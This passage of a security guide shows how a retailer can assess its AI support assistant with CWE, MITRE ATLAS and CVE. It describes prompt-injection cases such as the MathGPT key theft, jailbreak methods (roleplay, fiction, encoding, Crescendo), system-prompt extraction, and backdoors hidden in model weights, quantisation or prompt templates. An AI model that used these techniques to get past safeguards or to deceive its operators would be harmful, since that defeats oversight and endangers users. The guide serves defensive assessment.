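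| Acting on model output | CWE-77 (command injection), CWE-78 (operating-system command injection), CWE-94 and CWE-95 (code injection), CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) | The model outputs a command that a tool runs, or the address of a private server that a tool then contacts |
| Displaying replies | CWE-79 (cross-site scripting), CWE-116 (improper encoding of output) | A reply contains a script that runs in an employee's browser |
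| Granting permissions | CWE-862 (missing authorization), CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) | The tool server can delete orders although it only needs to read them |

The view lists "excessive agency", a common criticism of AI agents, as another name for CWE-250. Giving an agent too much power is an example of a weakness that was already known in other software.

Nine of these 13 were also in the 2025 Top 25, which @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) lists in full. The four AI-specific entries were not. Their absence doesn't show that they are harmless, because the ranking depends partly on how many CVE records use each entry, and CNAs have had little time to use the newer ones.

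The view also leaves out some Top 25 mistakes that matter to an AI application. It omits SQL injection (CWE-89), even though developers may put model output into a database query. It also omits CWE-639, in which a user gets someone else's data by changing an identifier such as an order number, and CWE-770, a failure to limit resource use, which can be expensive when every model call costs money. The retailer should therefore use the view together with the Top 25.

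### A model's output in a database query

Suppose a developer at the retailer writes the order lookup like this:

```
1  message  = read_customer_message()
2  prompt   = "Reply with only the order number in this message: " + message
3  order_no = ask_model(prompt)
4  rows     = run_query("SELECT item, address FROM orders
                         WHERE number = '" + order_no + "'")
5  show(rows)
```

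If a customer asks about order 10482, the model returns that number and the query finds the order. But a customer could also write that the order number is `x' OR '1'='1`. If the model copies this text, line 4 sends the database the following command:

`SELECT item, address FROM orders WHERE number = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The database returns every row that meets at least one of the two conditions. The second condition is always true, so the customer receives every order and address.

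The model followed the prompt, so training it to resist malicious instructions might not have helped. The attacker's text arrived through the model, and MITRE compares cases like this to second-order SQL injection, in which the text reaches the query indirectly, for example from a stored user profile.

A safer version replaces the last two lines:

```
4  if order_no is not exactly five digits: stop
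5  rows = run_query("SELECT item, address FROM orders
                     WHERE number = ? AND customer = ?",
                    order_no, logged_in_customer)
6  show(rows)
```

The question marks are placeholders for values that the database receives separately and never treats as part of the command, which removes the SQL injection weakness. The check on line 4 addresses unvalidated model output (CWE-1426). The customer condition stops people from reading someone else's order by giving its number (CWE-639). It works only because the application takes the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model.

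Line 2 still mixes the customer's text with the developer's instruction, which is CWE-1427. An attacker can still make the model return a different number, but can see only orders from their own account.

Placeholders don't help when the model writes the whole command. In an AI agent called Vibe-Trading, two tools passed the model's commands straight to the operating system, with no list of permitted commands and no approval step. According to the record in the Common Weakness Enumeration index, an attacker could plant instructions in a document or web page and run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. As with MS-Agent, a developer should isolate such a tool and allow only approved commands. The developer should also run it under an account with few permissions.

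### Choosing between CWE-1427, CWE-1426 and an ordinary weakness

VulnCheck filed the Vibe-Trading flaw under CWE-1427 alone, but the official mapping notes suggest that other entries belong there too.

CWE-1427 is Allowed provided the fault lies in how the product built the prompt. Under the CWE entry's guidance, analysts should consider other weaknesses if the main problem is a jailbreak, sensitive information in the prompt, or text from a third party that the product should not have trusted. The last case may apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in a document or web page, as in Vibe-Trading.

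MITRE labelled CWE-1426 "Discouraged" in a 2025 version of the entry because people often misinterpret it and its definition may change. Analysts should first look for a well-known weakness. MITRE suggests CWE-78 for operating-system commands, CWE-116 if the product should have encoded the output, and CWE-77 for most other prompt injection. CWE-1427, published one version after CWE-1426, is a more specific entry directly beneath CWE-77. Analysts can therefore probably use CWE-1427 in many cases where the older advice points to CWE-77.

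According to these notes, the Vibe-Trading record should arguably include CWE-78, as well as CWE-250 because the commands ran as root. The record also describes server-side request forgery, which is CWE-918. A company that searched for command injection by its CWE number would miss this record.

The retailer can usually choose an entry by asking which change to the code would have prevented the harm:

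| Finding | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The application puts a customer's message in the same block as the developer's rules | CWE-1427 | Developers need to change how the application builds the prompt |
| Model output becomes part of a database query | CWE-89 | A placeholder fixes it, whatever the model returns |
| A reply contains a script that runs in a browser | CWE-79 | Encoding the reply fixes it. CWE-1426 can describe the earlier mistake that led to it |
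| A reply promises a refund that the returns policy forbids | CWE-1426 | The text is harmless to other software, so only a check on its meaning would help |
| The application adds a stranger's web page to the prompt as if it were trusted | CWE-349, perhaps with CWE-1427 | The application accepts untrusted data alongside trusted data |

VulDB used the combination in the last row for the flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix. The refund finding would suit an internal report, but a CNA should hesitate before using CWE-1426 in a public record.

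In its notes on the view, MITRE says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. For example, CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name for a weakness, while the notes on CWE-1426 describe it as an attack that works against many weaknesses. MITRE attributes the difficulty to changing terminology, research that concentrates on attacks, and perhaps a shortage of detailed real-world examples.

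MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes a weakness as the underlying condition that makes an attack possible. For prompt injection, much of that condition is in the model, which often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Most applications built on language models share this problem to some degree, so finding CWE-1427 in the retailer's assistant is little help in judging whether it is better or worse than others. Findings about permissions and output handling are more informative because developers control both directly.

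### What CWE 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with a new data format. Its entry for CWE-1427 has labels for stages of AI development and use. "AI: Training" marks a stage at which the weakness can arise if the training doesn't account for malicious input. "AI: Prompting" marks tests that attack the system with prompts. These labels help the retailer direct its questions, since only the model's publisher can say how it trained the model, while the retailer can run the prompting tests itself.

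MITRE announced 16 new weaknesses in this version. Judging by their titles, none is specific to AI. One of the 16, CWE-1468, is a view, which leaves 15 new weaknesses. That fits the net increase of 12 in the total after MITRE withdrew three.

Nine of the 15 concern login sessions, credentials or identity, and some of these could affect an AI assistant. For example, CWE-1465 covers sessions that stay open after a user logs out. The retailer's assistant would have this weakness if its chat window could still look up orders after a customer logged out on a shared computer.

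The new format may break tools that read CWE data automatically. MITRE's change report shows that many entries have shorter names. For example, CWE-89 no longer has "SQL Injection" in its title, so a saved search should use the entry's number. MITRE has withdrawn CWE-613, on sessions that expire too late, so checklists that include it need updating. View 1448 is still available, according to MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*.

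### How many records use CWE-1427

GCVE's index of the Common Weakness Enumeration listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026. CNAs had published the latest six between 20 October and 11 November, which suggests use of the entry is growing quickly. VulnCheck published four of those six, so the growth may partly reflect one organisation's habits.

The 29 records are only a fraction of the prompt injection flaws in CVE. CWE-1427 has existed only since late 2024, and a CNA may choose CWE-77 or CWE-78 instead. The NVD may also show a broader type for the same flaw, because NIST uses a shortened version of CWE.

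A count from one index is weak evidence of the total number of flaws. To find relevant flaws, the retailer should search the NVD and GitHub's database for both the CWE number and the phrase "prompt injection".

### Review questions for developers and suppliers

The view is easier to use in a meeting if the retailer turns its entries into questions. For its own developers, it could ask:

| Question | Entries | Evidence |
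|---|---|---|
| Can a model file or uploaded document run code when a program opens it? | CWE-502, CWE-434 | A list of accepted formats and a test with a harmless file that tries to run code |
| Can a file name or web address lead a tool somewhere it shouldn't go? | CWE-22, CWE-918 | A list of permitted folders and servers |
| Where does outside text enter a prompt or template? | CWE-1427, CWE-1336, CWE-349 | The code that builds the prompt and the results of injection tests |
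| Where does model output reach a database, command line or code interpreter? | CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-89, CWE-94, CWE-95 | A list of every such place and the protection used there |
| What checks a reply before anyone sees it? | CWE-79, CWE-116, CWE-1426 | A test in which the model's reply contains a script |
| Does each tool check the customer's permission itself? | CWE-862, CWE-639 | A request for another customer's order |
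| What could an attacker do who controlled everything the model outputs? | CWE-250 | The permissions of the tool server's accounts |
| Who tested the model's settings, and on which tasks? | CWE-1434 | Error rates for each task |

The retailer should start with the questions about commands and permissions, where a mistake can do the most damage. It should also test the running system, because design review works best when combined with such tests, according to the CWE entry on prompt injection. Testers should try each attack several times. If the retailer adds image recognition to the system, it should also add a question about CWE-1039.

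The retailer usually can't read a commercial supplier's code, but it can ask how the supplier prevents repeated mistakes:

- Which types of weakness caused your vulnerabilities in the past two years, and what did you change to stop each type from recurring?
- Which tools can the model use by default, and under what account do they run?
- Which prompt injection tests do you run before a release, how many times do you repeat each one, and how often do the attacks succeed?

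CVE records provide a partial check on the first answer. Summers says a growing majority of them include weakness types from the CNA, which is often the supplier and knows the product well. If a supplier has published five path traversal flaws in two years and describes only five separate patches, a sixth flaw is likely. Help Net Security reports that CISA wants suppliers to eliminate common types of vulnerability and publish plans for dealing with the rest, so it is reasonable to ask for one.

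Some suppliers will decline to answer. The retailer can then record the refusal and limit what the product can access, for example by giving it a database account that can read order statuses but not addresses.

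## How MITRE ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems

A CWE review shows the retailer which mistakes its assistant contains, but not how an attacker would use them or what else an attacker might try. The retailer needs ATLAS for that, because ATLAS describes attackers' behaviour step by step, including steps that happen on the attacker's own computer and exploit no flaw in the retailer's software.

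### How the entries fit together

A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection, for instance, has three: direct (typed into the chat), indirect (placed in a document or web page) and triggered (set off by an event, such as an incoming email).

A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. A case study describes one attack, real or staged, as a series of steps that use techniques. Since October 2021, each technique's web page has shown examples from these steps, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). An analyst can look up a technique to see how somebody used it, or use a case study to list the techniques to defend against.

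Every entry has an identifier, which begins with AML.TA for tactics, AML.T for techniques and AML.M for mitigations. A sub-technique adds three digits to its parent's number. For example, indirect prompt injection is AML.T0051.001, a sub-technique of AML.T0051.

### The 16 tactics in order

The main page of ATLAS is a chart called the matrix, in which each tactic heads a column of techniques. The table below lists the tactics in the same order. The goals come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 data file, and the examples apply them to the retailer.

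| Tactic | Attacker's goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Reading the developers' blog to find out which model they use |
| Resource Development | Obtain tools, accounts and infrastructure | Publishing a poisoned model on a public hub |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Logging in with an employee's stolen password |
| AI Model Access | Get some form of access to the model | Opening the support chat |
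| Execution | Run malicious code | Hiding a program in a model file so that it runs during loading |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Planting a document that stays in the vector database |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Making the model call a tool that customers can't use directly |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Damaging a malicious model file so that a scanner can't process it |
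| Credential Access | Steal passwords and keys | Finding the hosted model's access key in a configuration file |
| Discovery | Learn how the system works from inside | Asking the assistant which tools it has |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems | Using a stolen token to get from the serving engine to the database |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | Making the assistant look up many orders |
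| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on the model | Testing messages on a private copy of the model |
| Command and Control | Send orders to compromised systems | Hiding the orders in normal traffic to an AI service |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | Copying addresses into a refund request that the attacker can read |
| Impact | Disrupt, damage or manipulate the system | Running up the bill for the hosted model |

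An attacker can skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order. One technique can also serve several tactics. For example, an attacker may jailbreak a model to get past its safety rules (Defense Evasion) or to use its tools (Privilege Escalation).

Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can get information from a model or put data into it. The attacker may know the model's internals completely, query it through a programming interface, use a product that contains it, or change the physical surroundings where its data is collected. The retailer gives every customer access to its model through the support chat, so it can't count on stopping an attack at this stage, whereas attackers on a conventional network usually have to break in before they can do much.

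An attacker can study the model without using the chat, because anyone can download its weights or buy access to the hosted backup model. MITRE points out that attackers can look for jailbreaks in a widely used model and then target other applications built on it.

AI Attack Staging covers preparations for attacking the model. The attacker may train a stand-in for the target, tamper with the target itself, or write inputs designed to mislead it. The attacker can then check that the attack works with a few queries to the real system or on an offline copy. According to MITRE, offline preparation is difficult to prevent, and these checks may be hard to detect.

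The retailer's logs might therefore contain nothing suspicious until the attacker sends a message that works. Limiting how many messages a customer can send does little against an attacker who has a copy of the model. But the attacker has no copy of the retailer's tool server, so the server's permission checks are harder to practise against, which is another reason to put the most important protections outside the model.

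### One technique, field by field

In an attack that ATLAS calls Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, an agent sends data to the attacker through one of its own tools. The entry contains the following information:

| Field | Content | Use in an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0086 | Lets a second reader find the same entry |
| Description | The attacker gets sensitive data into the input of a tool that can send or write something, such as an email | Shows what the attack requires, in this case a tool that can write |
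| Platform | Agentic AI | Helps to filter out techniques for other kinds of system |
| Maturity | Realized | Shows how strong the evidence is |
| ATT&CK reference | None | A reference would lead to a similar technique on conventional networks |
| Dates | Created 30 September 2025, modified 27 May 2026 | Show whether the entry has changed since the last assessment |

The tactic is Exfiltration. The four platforms are enterprise (conventional computer systems), predictive AI (which classifies or scores things), generative AI (which produces text or images) and agentic AI (which takes actions with tools). The retailer's assistant is both generative and agentic, and it runs on enterprise systems.

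Mitigations are separate entries with their own fields, including the project stage at which they apply. For example, Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000) is a policy measure for the planning stage. For the retailer, it would include keeping the model's name out of the developers' blog.

Sensible defences against AML.T0086 are to give each tool as few permissions as possible and to have a person approve anything that sends data outside the company. Some agents also refuse to call certain tools while the conversation contains untrusted text. But ATLAS describes a technique that gets round this defence by making the injected instructions take effect only after a later message (AML.T0094). The retailer should therefore test a defence before relying on it.

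### What the maturity levels mean

A technique's maturity is the level of evidence that it works or that attackers use it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system or in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the part of attackers.
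- Realized: an attacker has used the technique in a real incident.

The July 2026 file has 178 techniques and sub-techniques, of which 18 are rated Feasible, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized. By MITRE's rating, 62% of the entries have no known incident. The ratings are similar for the 65 techniques that apply to agentic AI, of which 25 are rated Realized.

Maturity can help the retailer decide what to test first, but only if the retailer also considers the harm each attack could do. The Realized entries include Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001), which covers an attacker's purchase of an ordinary computer or other device. Indirect prompt injection is only Demonstrated. An assessor who worked down from Realized would therefore consider the purchase of a device before instructions hidden in a document.

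Before launch, it would be better for the retailer to test the techniques that could expose customers' data or move money, starting with the Realized ones and then the Demonstrated ones. It can test techniques with less serious effects later. For a Feasible technique, it may be enough to record that it applies and check the rating again at the next review, unless the test takes little effort.

Some ratings also seem too low. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is rated Feasible, although its description cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is also rated Feasible, although the proof-of-concept code for the REMS flaw extracts the system prompt from a real product. The retailer should read a technique's description before dismissing it because of its rating.

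A parent technique can have a higher rating than some of its sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection is rated Realized because attackers have used the direct version, so an assessor concerned with poisoned documents needs to check the rating for the indirect version.

### Growth since 2020

The ATLAS website opened in June 2021, the year after the first version of the matrix, with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). ATLAS then had 16 tactics, and MITRE had imported 14 of them from ATT&CK, along with several techniques.

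The creation dates in the July 2026 file show how ATLAS's coverage has changed. The entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks date from October 2023. Several entries about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which the retailer's assistant uses to look up the returns policy, date from March 2025. In autumn 2025, MITRE worked with the company Zenity to add techniques for attacking AI agents, such as planting false memories and stealing passwords from an agent's configuration.

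Of the 178 entries, 33 date from 2026, and 23 of those apply to agents. MITRE has also begun to investigate new incidents quickly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) covers its investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the phase of industry-funded work that ended in April 2026 helped develop or update at least 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

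| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | About 35 | About 57 |

The technique counts for July 2026 come from the data file. The mitigation and case study counts in that row come from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), which the training company published in August. EC-Council gives 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, which is eight fewer than the July file. It probably used an earlier release, so its other totals may also be slightly out of date.

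Other published counts conflict. The November 2025 row comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same totals for version 5.4.0, which Vectra AI dates to February 2026. The total had almost certainly risen by then, because the July file contains six techniques that MITRE created in December 2025 and January 2026. LatticeFlow AI may have copied the older figures.

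ATLAS is released monthly, so any total soon becomes outdated. The retailer should record the release it used, such as "2026.07", along with the name and identifier of each technique. Names can change, as when LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation in 2025. Entries can also cite the wrong identifier. The July entry on using stolen session cookies gives AML.T0103 as the technique for stealing them, but that identifier belongs to Deploy AI Agent, and the correct one is AML.T0113.

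### Choosing the techniques that apply

Filtering by platform barely shortens the list for a system like the retailer's. Selecting only agentic AI reduces it from 101 techniques to 65, but excludes Valid Accounts, in which an attacker logs in with stolen credentials, and 32 other techniques for enterprise systems. If the retailer also selects the enterprise platform, the list grows to 98 techniques and excludes only the three that apply solely to predictive AI.

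A filter can also hide relevant entries. MITRE labels the sub-technique for using a stolen session cookie (AML.T0091.001) as predictive AI only, but its description mentions chat histories, agent control panels and customer-support systems. The label is probably a mistake, and it would hide the entry from an assessor who selected agentic AI and enterprise.

The retailer can narrow the list further by checking what each technique requires. Its assistant has no camera or other sensor, so Physical Environment Access doesn't apply. Planting false memories doesn't apply either if the assistant keeps no memory between chats. The retailer doesn't train its model, so it can't test for poisoned training data itself and has to ask the model's publisher. It should write down the reason for each exclusion, because adding memory or an image model later would make some of these techniques relevant.

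It also helps to go through the inventory and look for techniques that involve each part:

| Part of the system | Technique to consider | Maturity | What would make it apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Realized | Customers can type freely |
| Vector database | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Demonstrated | An outsider can add or change a document |
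| Downloaded model | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Realized | The file comes from a public hub |
| Python packages | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Realized | Packages install automatically from a public index |
| Tool server | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated | The model can choose which tool to call |
| Display of replies | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Demonstrated | The chat window loads images from addresses in a reply |
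| Hosted backup model | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Feasible | The retailer pays for each request |

A single technique rarely describes a whole attack, so the retailer can also start with an outcome it wants to prevent and work backwards. For fraudulent refunds, the outcome is Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000). To cause it, an attacker would need the assistant to open a refund request, which is AI Agent Tool Invocation. The attacker could make the assistant do that with direct prompt injection, using the support chat for access. The retailer can test for this by typing instructions into the chat that try to open a refund for another customer's order.

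MITRE describes ATLAS Navigator as a web application for annotating the matrix, so an assessor can use it to mark which techniques apply and which the retailer has tested. The ATLAS matrix also has a filter for maturity. MITRE's Knowledge Graph lets users explore and query the links between entries. Cunningham and Dotter say that MITRE has developed code for staging test attacks, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots, and that in May it planned to release the code publicly.

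### How ATLAS and ATT&CK divide the work

An attacker could steal an employee's password, log in to the retailer's network, and then change the assistant's configuration. ATT&CK covers the first two steps in more detail, and ATLAS covers the last. The two catalogues overlap so that analysts can describe the whole attack. In the July 2026 file, 28 of the 101 ATLAS techniques refer to an ATT&CK technique, often with a description of how it applies to AI systems.

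ATT&CK is much larger. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October gives 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone, and 703 strategies for detecting them. The retailer's security team should use ATT&CK for the servers, accounts and network around the assistant, especially to decide what to monitor.

ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap, since both include attacks that use AI against ordinary targets. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, but it also includes deepfakes and malware that uses a language model to write commands, and the victims of these may have no AI system. ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled", and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. The previous major version, released in April, had already added techniques and campaigns involving attackers' use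 of AI, according to the security blog Hermes Codex.

ATT&CK excludes behaviour that MITRE has seen only in a lab, so an AI technique's inclusion there is good evidence that attackers use it. The retailer can therefore use ATT&CK to check maturity ratings in ATLAS. For example, ATLAS rates OS Credential Dumping (extracting passwords from a computer's memory or files) as Demonstrated, but ATT&CK lists it because attackers use it against ordinary computers. The lower rating in ATLAS seems to mean only that MITRE has no record of an incident involving an AI system, so the retailer shouldn't treat the technique as theoretical.

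ATLAS can also fall behind changes to ATT&CK. In April 2026, ATT&CK replaced its Defense Evasion tactic with two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In July, ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion, with a reference to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005, which now belongs to Stealth, as the security company SCYTHE explains. An analyst who follows the reference without checking it could therefore file an attack that disables security software under Stealth instead of Defense Impairment.

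### Limits of an ATLAS entry

A technique entry doesn't list affected versions, so a scanner can't match it to an inventory the way it matches a CVE record. If the retailer notes that direct prompt injection applies to its assistant, it has found an attack to test for but hasn't yet found a flaw. Upgrading the model may make the attack harder, but the technique will still apply, and the retailer will have to repeat the test to learn whether the upgrade helped.

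The entries also give no likelihood. One real incident, however old, may be enough for a Realized rating, and the rating doesn't show how often attackers succeed. ATLAS techniques have no equivalent of EPSS, so the retailer has to estimate likelihood from its own logs, its test results and how easily an outsider could carry out the attack.

ATLAS case studies depend on what people discover, submit and publish. A security company has good reason to publicise an attack it has demonstrated, while a retailer that loses money to an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Attacks that leave few traces are also less likely to become case studies. The number of case studies for a technique is therefore a poor measure of how common it is, and a retailer shouldn't skip a test because ATLAS contains no incident at a similar company.

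## Attacks on models that have no vulnerability record

Somebody can still attack the assistant through its model even if the retailer has upgraded every package, its scanner reports no vulnerabilities, and its developers have fixed every weakness from the CWE review. The model's response to text from strangers depends on its training, and there is usually no corrected version of the model to install.

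ATLAS lists techniques for five families of these attacks. Most of the measurements below come from systems built before 2025. They show that an attack can work, but not how often it would work on the retailer's model in late 2026, so the retailer has to test that itself.

### Inputs altered to mislead a model

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into groups, such as spam and ordinary email. In Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), an attacker changes an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong group. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which change works best. Without a copy, the attacker can try variations and see how the model classifies them, but MITRE says this method takes more queries and is generally less effective.

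In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber attacked Cylance's antivirus product, which used a model to recognise malware. They created a single string that they could add to the end of a malicious file to get it past the model.

Some attackers need no calculation. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California using stolen identities. He put photos of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfie required by the identity service ID.me. He collected at least $3.4 million. The face comparison was correct each time, because both photos showed the same man.

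Developers can make a classifier more resistant by training it on altered inputs with the correct labels. However, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, warns that a more robust model may be less accurate on normal inputs. It also cites a proof that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

Published tests of these defences may also be too easy. Spring and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume the attacker makes only small changes, because those are easier to analyse. A real attacker who can change a file can usually change as much of it as they like.

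The retailer's assistant reads only text, so the retailer can wait to address this family of attacks until it accepts photos of damaged goods. An employee should then check expensive claims.

### Poisoned training data

In Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), an attacker adds, removes or changes some of the examples a model learns from. The effect can remain after the developer has deleted the data.

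Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations with users. A group of them sent it abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Developers of today's large models usually choose the training data in advance, but they can't fully control it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a dataset may be a list of links to files on other people's servers. Anyone who controls one of those servers could replace a file after the developer has checked it.

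An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. In 2021, researchers at Microsoft Research studied Android apps from Google Play that contained AI models. They found 54 in which an attacker could add a backdoor to the model, including apps for recognising banknotes and checking faces.

The retailer can compare its model file's hash or signature with the publisher's. It should also test the exact version it will run, not just the original file. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Researchers have made a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation.

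These checks can't rule out a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive safety training, and that theorists have described a type that no test could detect, although nobody has shown that it is practical.

An attacker can also tamper with a model without changing its weights. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). Many models come with a template that combines the developer's instructions and the user's message into the format the model expects. An attacker can hide an extra instruction in the template, and the serving engine, working as designed, then adds that instruction to every prompt.

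A file format that can't run code doesn't prevent this, so the retailer should also compare the template and related settings with the publisher's originals.

Poisoning the assistant's document store is a different technique, and the retailer has more control over this one. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single malicious document changed a model's answers. The retailer can limit who may add documents, and it can delete a malicious one without retraining anything.

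### Copying a model or its data through queries

An attacker can learn a lot from a model by querying it, a technique that ATLAS calls Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024). To copy a model, the attacker sends it many queries, each of which can look like normal use, and trains another model to reproduce the answers.

In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley copied commercial translation services in this way, and their copies translated nearly as well as the originals. They then used the copies to find inputs that fooled the originals. On the Google Translate and Systran websites, these inputs changed chosen words, produced vulgar text or made sentences disappear from the translation.

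Language models can also repeat their training data. If an attacker supplies the beginning of a text from that data, the model may continue the text word for word. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes matched an address to the wrong owner.

Hidden instructions are often easier to extract. A few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same requests can expose any document the application has put in the prompt.

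The weights of the retailer's model are public, so nobody needs to steal it, but the retailer should worry about what it adds to the model. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post for CISA, Lai and Spring mention a cautious policy of restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. If the retailer trained its model further on old support chats, which contain customers' addresses, this policy would rule out a public chat window unless the retailer removed the personal data before training.

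The limits on queries and output detail that NVIDIA suggests only slow extraction down, and they can inconvenience honest users.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection (AML.T0051) works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. A database can receive a customer's words separately from the command, as in the order lookup with placeholders, but a language model has no equally reliable way to separate them.

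MathGPT was a public website that answered maths questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn each question into a Python program, then ran the program. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tried several ways of overriding the site's instructions. According to MITRE, he obtained the site's access key for GPT-3 and ran a denial-of-service attack. He could have used the key to use up the site's budget.

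The developers replaced the key and filtered certain prompts. The new key addressed the exposure of the old one, but a filter for known prompts may miss reworded versions. Isolating the Python programs from the key would have protected it whatever code the model wrote.

Model developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions over other text. Application developers can mark untrusted passages, remove instructions from them, or use a second model to look for attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say none of these defences gives full protection, and they suggest designing the application on the assumption that an injection will succeed.

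One such design uses two models with different permissions. In the retailer's case, the first model would read the customer's message but have no tools. It could output only an order number and one choice from a fixed list, such as "where is my parcel". Ordinary code would check this output before passing it to a second model that can use tools. A customer could still trick the first model into making the wrong choice, but couldn't send the second model a new instruction. This design would make the assistant less able to handle unusual requests.

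### Jailbreaks

In LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), an attacker bypasses a model's safety training or the filters around it. The attacker may ask the model to play a character, present a forbidden request as fiction, or encode the request so that a filter doesn't detect it. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually approaches the forbidden subject. Researchers first did this by hand and later had another language model write the messages.

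Developers can respond to each new jailbreak with more training and filters, but this has limits. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. NIST explains that the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of systems with a finite number of rules.

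The proof shows that the prompt exists, but not how long it would take to find. If a better filter lengthens the search from ten minutes to a month, most people who want an undeserved refund will give up. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar argument for testing before launch, which can make an attack take more effort than many attackers are willing to put in.

Filters can also fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Another defence, SmoothLLM, sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model and combines the answers. An attack that depends on exact wording may then fail, but each extra copy takes more compute.

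Since many vendors exclude jailbreaks from vulnerability reports, the retailer can't expect CVE to warn it about new ones.

### What a product listing cannot express

Whether an attack gets a CVE record is partly accidental. In 2019 another group of researchers trained a copy of the model that Proofpoint used to filter email and used it to write messages that got past the real filter. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) compares this with the attack on Cylance. The Proofpoint flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-20634, while the Cylance flaw received a note from CERT/CC but no CVE identifier.

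*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, its authors knew of only one NVD entry about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, the Proofpoint record.

A product can have a record for prompt injection even when the model inside it has none. CVE-2023-29374 covers old versions of LangChain in which an injected prompt could run code on the machine. The retailer's scanner would report those versions until they were upgraded. The upgrade would remove one dangerous use of the model's output, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

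CVE records usually describe a mistake in a product, but CVE-2004-2761 describes a weakness in an algorithm rather than a faulty line of code. The algorithm, MD5, computes fingerprints of files, and attackers can create two files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues compare this record with a CERT/CC note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights. According to the note, which lists no CVE identifier, attackers can make such classifiers give wrong answers.

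An identifier for gradient descent would be less useful than the one for MD5. Developers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but gradient descent has no equally practical replacement. Nearly every AI product would match the record, so an alert wouldn't help the retailer choose between products.

**Success that varies.** Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds 2% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

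1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

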